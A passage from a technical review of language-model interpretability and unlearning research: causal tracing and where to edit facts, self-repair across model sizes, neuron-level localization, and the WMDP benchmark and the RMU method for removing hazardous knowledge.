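In the clean run, the model processes the prompt and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter saves every internal state, meaning the contents of the residual stream at each token after each layer. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. This obscures which building the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001. In the third run, the experimenter keeps the noise but restores the saved clean state at a single token and layer, and the model computes everything after that point as normal.

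Suppose that restoring one particular state brings the probability back up to 0.4. The indirect effect of that state is

P(restored) − P(corrupted) = 0.4 − 0.001 = 0.399,

or 43% of the 0.922 that the noise took away. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of the states that matter for the answer. The map shows where information about Seattle passes through the network, but not directly which weights put it there.

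### The same pattern from 334 million to 20 billion parameters

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring states in two regions raised the corrupted-run probability most. One was the last few layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring a single state at layer 15 recovered, on average, 8.7 of the 18.5 percentage points lost.

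To separate the roles of MLPs and attention, Meng and colleagues restored the output of only one or the other. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt. They then tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits generalized best at the last token of the name, around layer 18, close to where the tracing effects were strongest.

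The tracing result itself is solid. *pyvene* (2024), which describes a software library for such experiments, reproduced the main GPT-2 XL figure. Meng and colleagues also found the same broad pattern in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and two smaller GPT-2 models. These models span a sixtyfold range of sizes.

Some details did change in the larger models. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, attention in the first few layers mattered more at the last token of the name. This may be because attention weights hold more of the factual knowledge in these models, or because they have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL (28 and 44, compared with 48) and so have to combine the tokens of a name within a layer or two. In GPT-NeoX-20B, restoring a state before the last token of the name made the correct answer less likely, whereas in smaller models it had little effect. The layers with the strongest effects also differed from model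 to model. Size may not explain any of these differences, since GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B also combine attention and MLP outputs slightly differently from GPT-2.

Meng and colleagues traced GPT-NeoX-20B but did not test in that study whether the traces predicted the best layer to edit. Researchers still use tracing to decide which layers to edit in small models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and edited layers 3 to 10 based on the result.

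### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

The agreement Meng and colleagues found was between two averages. Tracing effects and edit success can both be highest in the middle layers on average even if neither predicts the other for any single fact. Even the averages do not always agree. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared them layer by layer in two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well across many layers with weak tracing effects.

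Hase and colleagues made the comparison for individual facts. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many of the traces peaked outside the layers that MEMIT edits, which are 4 to 9 in their numbering (they count from 1, so these are the layers 3 to 8 mentioned earlier). They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, one layer at a time, and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain it achieved:

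rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises p from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

Edits at layer 6 worked slightly worse for facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer (correlation −0.13), although they should have worked better if tracing shows where to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone for 1.6%, and the two together for 94.8%.

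The figure of 94.7% overstates how informative the choice of layer is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation must come from failed edits at the last layer. Because so many edits succeeded, there was also little variation left for tracing to explain. Success on rephrased prompts varied more, and the layer accounted for 27.9% of that variation. Adding the tracing effect raised this to only 30.3%, so tracing is still a poor guide to where to edit.

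Hase and colleagues then tried editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely. One was to erase a fact by making the true answer less probable, which is close to unlearning. Tracing improved the prediction of success on this task by at most 0.3 percentage points. It helped most in a task they call Fact Forcing, where the edit must make the model give the true answer even though noise obscures the subject, as in the corrupted run. With fine-tuning, tracing improved the prediction by about 3 points. Fact Forcing has little practical use, and even in this task, editing the same early-to-middle layer every time worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

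The result held for GPT-2 XL, for the ZsRE questions, and when facts were located by setting states to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. But Hase and colleagues tested only GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and they warn that their conclusions may not apply to models larger than GPT-J.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

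Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. If five layers each add one unit in favor of "Seattle", editing a sixth layer to add ten units in favor of "Paris" will make the model favor "Paris". Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. But they note that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so where information enters the stream should matter.

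*The Anatomy of an Edit* compared the internals of models after successful and failed edits. In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers did the most to promote the new answer. This fits the idea of overriding, since attention at that depth could pick up the new answer from any of several earlier layers.

Traces also depend on wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third phrasing. Someone who wants an edit to hold for every phrasing can't choose one layer that matches all three traces. Fine-tuning also changes the network as it goes. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that the components that matter before training may not be the ones that matter afterward, although gradient-based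 methods predicted the later ones better than other methods did.

### Finding the lookup instead of the output

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), a later study, found that location can matter a great deal. It divides the recall of a fact into two stages, fact lookup and extraction. When a model completes "Fact: LeBron James plays the sport of", MLPs in fairly early layers first look up the fact by adding information about basketball to the residual stream at the athlete's name. Later attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) and MLPs then extract the fact by moving that information to the end of the prompt and turning it into the next word.

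Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the output, so components in either the lookup or the extraction stage can score highly. Guo and colleagues expected tracing to favor extraction, because many facts share the same extraction components while lookup is more spread out. Tracing did pick out later MLPs in Gemma-7B, but in Gemma-2-9B it also picked out some of the lookup layers.

To find the lookup stage, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on a set of 1,567 athletes from three sports. The probe predicted an athlete's sport from the model's internal state after each layer. Its accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. CounterFact has too many different answers for such a probe, so they worked backward from the answer. They first found the components that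 act directly on it, then the MLPs that affect it most through those components.

They then fine-tuned only the chosen components, using the same number of weights for lookup as for causal tracing. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions as well as the original prompt. The table shows how often a model still chose the original answer, using numbers from the first version of the study by Guo and colleagues. Lower is better, and random guessing would give 25%.

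| Weights trained | Unlearning all basketball players (Gemma-7B) | Editing 16 athletes (Gemma-7B) | Editing 16 CounterFact facts (Gemma-2-9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 84.9% | 94.5% | 48.1% |
| Fact lookup | 11.0% | 10.8% | 29.5% |
| All MLPs | 27.9% | 16.6% | 39.0% |
| Whole model | 19.6% | 15.5% | 41.1% |

On the original CounterFact prompts, all four choices of where to edit reduced the old answer to zero. On rephrased prompts, causal tracing and lookup were also about equal, at 3.2% and 3.5%. Rephrasing, the usual test of generalization, would therefore have missed the difference that multiple-choice questions revealed. The answer to a rephrased prompt is still the same word, so the model can use the same extraction components, but it may use others for a multiple-choice question.

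The comparison for the 16 athletes is harder to interpret, because after the edit based on causal tracing, the model still gave the old answer 58.6% of the time even on the edit's own prompt. The later version avoids this problem, since all the methods did about equally well on the original prompt. Its results are averaged over three models and sets of 16 and 64 athletes. In multiple choice, models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others.

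Lookup edits also resisted relearning better than edits based on causal tracing. Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited according to causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the lost accuracy, and those edited at the lookup stage about 20%. But edits that trained the whole model, all the MLPs or randomly chosen components gave results close to those of lookup edits, so this test is stronger evidence against causal tracing than for lookup. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7%, so the results barely distinguish the methods.

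Training only the lookup stage has a moderate advantage over training the whole model, between 5 and 12 percentage points in the table. It also did less harm to general ability. After the athlete edits, the MMLU score was 61.1% when only the lookup stage was trained and 57.3% when the whole model was trained.

### What each study means by "where"

Hase and colleagues tested whether a model gives the new answer after an edit. A strong enough change at almost any layer can achieve that, so it matters little where the old fact was stored. Guo and colleagues also tested whether a different kind of question could still retrieve the old answer. An edit to the extraction stage leaves "basketball" in the residual stream at the athlete's name, where another route can still use it, whereas an edit to the lookup stage changes the information available to every later route. Using probes, they found that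 after edits based on causal tracing, the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly.

The two studies also recommend similar layers. Hase and colleagues advise always editing an early-to-middle MLP, as ROME and MEMIT already do. The lookup layers in Gemma-7B are 2 to 7, which largely overlap with the layers MEMIT edits in GPT-J, 3 to 8. Both models have 28 layers. Guo and colleagues compared the lookup MLPs with all MLPs and with randomly chosen ones, but not with a fixed band of early ones. Adding that comparison would show whether finding the mechanism is worth the effort or whether a simple rule about depth would work as well.

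Such questions are hard to settle in an ordinary model because there is no independent record of where it stores a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created one in *LACUNA*. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the details of 1,200 invented people, such as phone numbers and driver's licenses. They divided the people into six groups, assigned each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, and let the text about that group change only those weights. Leading unlearning methods stopped the models from giving out the details but mostly missed the right weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple gradient-based method that was given the correct locations erased the details and withstood the attacks.

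Knowing accurately where a fact is stored would, then, be valuable for unlearning. But these models store the details in a small set of weights only because the experimenters forced them to. Ordinary pretraining doesn't impose this restriction, so a fact learned that way may not be stored in such a compact location.

### No test above 20 billion parameters

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of either comparison on a model with more than 20 billion parameters. The largest model in the fact-by-fact test of tracing had 6 billion, and the largest in the lookup experiments had 9 billion. For their edits at 72 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues started from a layer found by trial in a smaller model, so their success doesn't show whether tracing or a search for the lookup stage would have found a better layer.

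Choosing the layer well is still worthwhile. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* got significantly better edits by training only layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J than by updating every layer. For a larger model, a developer can start from the proportional rule, then try neighboring layers and include multiple-choice questions when testing the edits.

The missing experiment would not need much compute. Hase and colleagues used a single Nvidia A6000 chip, which took about 12 hours to trace their facts and 8 hours to test one editing method across the layers. Tracing time grows with the number of parameters and the number of layers. For a model with 72 billion parameters and 80 layers, the same work would take roughly 500 chip-hours, spread over several chips because the model would not fit on one. This estimate assumes editing by fine-tuning, since ROME would also need a covariance matrix for every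 layer tested.

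## How redundancy and localization change with model size

A model with 72 billion parameters has more room for a fact than a model with 7 billion, but it doesn't necessarily store the fact more redundantly or make it harder to remove. A fact can be spread over many parts of a network without being redundant. Suppose "Seattle" needs 10 units of support to beat every other answer. If three groups of neurons can each supply 10 units alone, someone who wants to remove the fact has to disable all three. If 100 neurons supply 0.1 units each, the fact is spread more widely, but disabling a few of them is enough to change the answer.

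Redundancy also matters more for unlearning than for editing. An edit only has to make the new answer score higher than the old one, whereas unlearning has to disable every group of neurons that could still produce the old answer. Even a network that stores a fact only once can make up for some damage, because later layers change their output when their input changes.

### How networks make up for damage

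A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an experimenter can calculate how much the layer contributes directly to the logit of a particular answer. Removing the layer should lower that logit by at least as much, since later layers that rely on its output would also work less well.

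McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing a layer's contribution usually lowers the logit of the model's leading answer by less than the layer had added. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 CounterFact prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on unrelated prompts. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then added more to the answer than before. Late MLPs, which normally push the leading answer down, did so less once the attention layer that promoted it was gone. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits.

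The Hydra effect is named after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. An earlier explanation was that networks learn this self-repair from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout as the general cause because their model was trained without it. Unlike causal tracing, some methods locate facts by removing components. Self-repair complicates these methods because removing an important component may change the output very little.

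Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

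Some of this repair happens because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's length before computing its logits. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the division leaves the other components' contributions slightly larger. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes about 14.8, so the logit falls by 0.2 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they call the figure rough.

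Other repair comes from neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit drops by only 0.3. Different neurons do this on different texts. For one head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten neurons that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied, so an experimenter would have had no fixed set of backup neurons to remove along with the head.

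Neither mechanism requires a second copy of any information. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families and sizes, but it varied too much from token to token for them to summarize it with one reliable number per model. They also discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that many layers can do the same job and each does it only if no earlier layer has. If that is right, a deeper network has more layers that can compensate, so larger models, which are usually deeper, should repair themselves better.

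### Equal damage in models of six sizes

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse when comparing six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. (This is a different team from the Gupta and colleagues who studied repeated edits.) All six models saw the same training data in the same order, which makes them unusually suitable for studying the effects of size.

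The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". All six models give the right name the higher logit at least 99% of the time, and their average scores are about 4 to 5. Some attention heads, called retrieval heads, attend to "Mary" in the sentence and raise its logit. Others, called copy-suppression heads, attend to the name the model is about to output and lower its logit.

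Gupta and colleagues set the outputs of the strongest retrieval heads to zero and accounted for the result as follows:

harm = deficit − suppression release − backup − normalization

The deficit is what the removed heads used to add to Mary's lead. Suppression release is how much less the copy-suppression heads now subtract. Backup is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and normalization is the effect of rescaling. Harm is the remaining drop in Mary's lead at the output.

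Ten retrieval heads contribute much more in some models than in others, so Gupta and colleagues compared the models at an equal deficit of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model repaired about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The 12-billion-parameter model repaired only about 0.12, leaving a deficit of about 0.38.

Another test used 2,000 new prompts with deficits of about 0.8 logits. The table gives the results in logits, and harm is negative where Mary's lead grew.

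| Model | Deficit | Suppression release | Backup | Normalization | Harm | Harm as share of deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −8% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −28% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 54% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 68% |
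| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 68% |

Self-repair seems to drop in a step rather than decline gradually as models grow. The three smaller models repaired all the damage, while more than half of it remained in the three larger ones, and the two largest hardly differed. Among the smaller models, the smallest relied mainly on suppression release, and the next two almost entirely on backup. Since there is only one trained model of each size, some of the jump between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters could be due to chance differences between training runs.

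Gupta and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference in suppression release. In the undamaged 410-million-parameter model, the copy-suppression heads reduce Mary's lead over John by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest model. The smaller model's middle layers favor Mary more strongly than its final output does, so suppression may correct an overshoot. When the retrieval heads fail, the overshoot shrinks and less correction is needed. The two largest models show no overshoot and have little suppression to release. But the overshoot depends on the choice of score, and disappears at every size if "Mary" is compared with the average of all other tokens instead of with "John". The explanation also fits the smallest model best, since suppression release contributed almost nothing at 1 and 1.4 billion parameters.

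The backup results show most clearly why more redundancy does not always make a model more resistant to damage. Gupta and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that accounted for 90% of the positive backup response from attention. It contained 1 head in the 1-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Those 34 heads do reduce the harm, which rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits when the experimenters held them at their normal outputs so that they could not respond to the damage. Yet the larger model gets less net protection from its backup heads, despite having far more of them. This may be because other heads change in the opposite direction and cancel much of the benefit, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this explanation.

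The researchers checked the trend in OPT, a family of models from Meta. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, suppression release offset less of the damage as models grew from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and in the largest it made the damage slightly worse. This comparison leaves out backup and normalization, so it does not measure the final harm. A separate test measured the final harm after storing the retrieval heads' weights at low precision (4 bits each), which damaged the heads without switching them off. Harm was 41% of the deficit in the smallest OPT model and 98% in the largest. In Pythia it rose from 55% to 91%, though not steadily. When the researchers removed half of the attention heads at random, they found no consistent trend with size.

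These results all concern one circuit, which copies a name from the prompt. They may not hold for factual recall, because the name task does not require the model to recall anything from its weights, and the circuit consists of attention heads, whereas MLPs perform much of the lookup of stored facts. The model in the Hydra experiment was about the same size as Pythia-6.9B and restored around 70% of the lost logits in its middle layers while recalling facts, compared with 32% for Pythia-6.9B on the name task. The experiments differ in the models' training, the parts removed and the score, so they do not contradict each other, but they suggest that the task may affect self-repair as much as size does.

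### A smaller share of neurons, but a larger number

Someone who wants to remove knowledge also needs to know how much of the intact network a computation uses. One way to measure this is to count neurons, the entries in an MLP's hidden layer. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons on each token and set the others to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, raised the loss by only 2.9%.

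This result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, extends the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixes the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measures how many neurons each model needs to stay within that limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises about 20-fold (36 × 21.5/37.9).

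| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Approximate rise per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 60% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 50% |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 20% |

The last column is calculated from the first and last model in each family. In all four families, the share fell and the number rose as models got larger, but the number rose at such different rates that a forecast for a much larger model would depend heavily on which family it was based on.

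Whether larger models are more localized depends on whether the goal is to edit a model or to explain its whole computation. Edits can avoid unrelated text more easily when each token needs a smaller share of the model's neurons. That share is 38% in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 22% in the largest, so the largest is more localized by this measure. But a token in the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons, and someone explaining the whole computation would have to find and understand all of them. The largest model is therefore much less localized when measured by the number of neurons needed.

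Both figures include everything needed to predict a token, such as grammar, topic and style, so they don't count only the neurons that hold a fact. The test also can't show whether the extra neurons in a larger model are spare copies or make finer distinctions. And it is stricter for larger models, because they start from a lower loss. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 from a loss of 3, but only 0.058 from a loss of 2. This tighter limit may explain some of the increase in the number of neurons.

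### Several sets of neurons for one fact

There is direct evidence that models store individual facts redundantly, but it covers too few model sizes to show a trend. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied what they call degenerate knowledge neurons, which are separate sets of neurons that can each produce the same fact but also help store different facts. In their illustration, a set of four neurons and a set of two can each supply Delta as the dominant variant of COVID-19. The set of four also stores the capital of China, and the set of two also stores the capital of the United States.

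If B₁ to Bₛ are the sets for one fact, and P is the probability of the correct answer when only certain sets are active, the definition requires that

P(all sets) ≈ P(Bᵢ) for every i, and P(no sets) is much lower than P(Bᵢ).

To find such sets, Chen and colleagues grouped strongly connected neurons and kept the groups that could express the fact alone. They then suppressed the groups one after another in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B. As long as one group remained, the probability of the right answer generally fell by less than 20%. When they suppressed the last group, the total drop rose to roughly 40–60%. An unlearning method that disabled all but one of the groups would thus have done little to suppress the fact.

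This experiment provides limited evidence about redundancy. The search keeps only groups of neurons that can express the fact alone, so it shows that such groups exist but not how common they are. Even with every group suppressed, the correct answer kept around half of its original probability, so other neurons probably supported it too. Suppressing more neurons would also impair the model's recall of other facts, which each group helps to store.

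Ordinary fine-tuning seems to change many of these neurons without a search to locate them first. When Chen and colleagues trained both models on new versions of facts, the neurons that changed most overlapped by about 80% with the degenerate sets, compared with about 3% or less for randomly chosen neurons. Fine-tuning may do well as an editing method partly because it can simultaneously change several of the sets that support an answer.

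*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship program, also suggests that facts are widely distributed, though it doesn't count separate copies. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. The model could have several complete copies of the fact, or many neurons could each add a little support, giving more in total than the answer needs.

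Chen and colleagues' suppression test could distinguish copies of a fact from many small contributions, because suppressing the last copy produces a sudden drop, while suppressing small contributions produces a gradual decline. Running the test on the same facts in all six Pythia models would show whether the number of copies grows with size. Comparing GPT-2 with LLaMA2-7B can't show this, because the two models differ in design and training data as well as size.

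### Whether neurons stay readable as models grow

Many neurons are easier to work with if each has a clear meaning. For years, most interpretability researchers thought that few did, because they had found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to translate a model's internal states into more readable features.

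Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disputes this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but says the exact percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

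The essay's best evidence about size comes from image recognition. Cammarata trained versions of one improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models follow the same pattern, it could explain why larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Each neuron would apply to less text, and describing each token in more detail would take more neurons. Precise edits would also be easier, because changing the neuron for one car would not affect how the model represents others.

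Other researchers have reached compatible conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations built from MLP neurons need no more components than those built from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that models compress concepts in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, where the interference would be too damaging.

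Goodfire's technical study also tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. Given a description, another model could judge with 95% accuracy whether a passage was one on which the neuron fires or random text. But Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic, and their detailed measurements all come from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

The choice of model may have made neurons look cleaner than they usually are. Tigges and colleagues left the one expert that is active on every token out of the test. According to inneratom-ai, including it raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. Expert neurons may also seem selective because the router has already sorted the tokens they receive. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens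 with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai does not report this check for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

Another objection is to the text used in the tests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes repeating them on gibberish, on new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks matter most for unlearning, because people who want the removed knowledge will not limit themselves to ordinary questions. The post also points out that no one outside the leading laboratories knows whether the findings apply to the unpublished architectures used there.

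Even a readable neuron can be hard to remove without side effects. Shone and Dunlap describe one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the writer of the Gospel of John. Switching it off to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools would also weaken an answer about the Bible. Readable neurons may be more useful for checking what an unlearning method has done. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses them this way, and its results suggest that most of the methods tested hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

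## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and testing whether it is gone

Most research on removing hazardous knowledge from language models, including Shone and Dunlap's, uses the multiple-choice Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). In 2024, the RMU method lowered WMDP scores to near chance in models with 7, 34 and 47 billion parameters. Since then, researchers working with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer have found that much of the knowledge remains after this kind of unlearning.

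### An exam on neighboring knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, spent more than $200,000 writing 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Because a public exam on how to build weapons would help people build them, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a small part of it. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the team withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish.

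Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, two open chat models, scored about the same on those private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a fair stand-in. Li and colleagues infer that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but they don't infer that a high-scoring model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a plan.

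Unlearning a whole subject differs from unlearning a home address because nobody can list every document that taught the model the subject. Li and colleagues instead used a sample of biology papers from PubMed and cybersecurity documents from GitHub as the forget set. They did not use the exam questions for unlearning. For the retain set, they had prepared harmless texts on the same subjects, but general Wikipedia articles worked better because training on closely related text retaught the model some of the unwanted material. They did not unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss of ordinary chemical knowledge.

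### How RMU scrambles one layer

Gradient ascent works on a model's predictions. RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on its internal states instead. The developer picks one layer and compares the residual stream there in two copies of the model. M(t) is the state at token t in the original, which stays frozen, and M′(t) is the state in the copy under training. The two loss terms are

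forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖M′(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over ordinary tokens of ‖M′(t) − M(t)‖²

and training minimizes forget loss + α × retain loss. The double bars with the square mean the sum of squared differences. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, which the developer draws once and then keeps. The number c sets how far along that direction the target lies, and α sets how much ordinary text counts.

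Suppose a state has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). Two hazardous tokens, perhaps the names of two viruses, start at (1, 2) and (2, −1). Their forget losses are 5² + 6² = 61 and 4² + 9² = 97, and training moves both toward (6, 8). Once they reach it, their states are identical, so later layers can't distinguish the two viruses. The new state is also more than four times as long as either original, and Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers process such long states poorly. An ordinary token at (2, 1) has a retain loss of zero if it doesn't move and 0.25 if it moves to (2.5, 1).

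RMU changes the weights of only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory and makes it practical on larger models. Every other layer keeps its original weights, so any facts about viruses stored in those layers remain after unlearning. The model just can't retrieve them, because the states that reach those layers no longer identify the subject.

### Zephyr, Yi and Mixtral side by side

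Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 47 billion parameters. Each cell shows the scores before and after unlearning. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
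| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The two larger models, Yi and Mixtral, started with more hazardous knowledge than Zephyr and finished at nearly the same level. In biosecurity, RMU removed 84% of Zephyr's accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, 89% of Yi's and 82% of Mixtral's. MMLU scores fell by no more than two points. This is good evidence that RMU can work on larger models, and few unlearning studies of the time covered such a range of sizes. But three models from different developers can't establish a trend with size.

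The results also can't show whether RMU is the best method at 34 billion parameters. On Zephyr-7B, it clearly beat three competitors. SCRUB removed the most biosecurity knowledge of the three, but the model still answered 43.8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, and its rating on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.43. Because the competitors did so poorly on the small model, Li and colleagues did not run them on the larger ones.

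RMU's damage was also uneven across subjects, which the MMLU average doesn't show. RMU preserved knowledge of college biology and computer science but removed introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and Fleming (2025) searched for gaps in harmless knowledge that standard benchmarks don't cover. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of test questions that the original model could answer. Because the questions came from a search for gaps, this figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would run into one.

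### What a score near 25% measures

The testing program counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit as the model's answer. A score near 25% therefore means that the model no longer favors the right letter. Because a model might hold knowledge it does not express, Li and colleagues made two further checks.

Linear probes were trained on half the questions to predict the right answer from the unlearned models' internal states, then tested on the other half. They did only slightly better than chance at every layer and in both reported model sizes. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than it seems, because RMU works by scrambling the internal states that probes read. A probe can therefore fail even when the weights still hold every fact.

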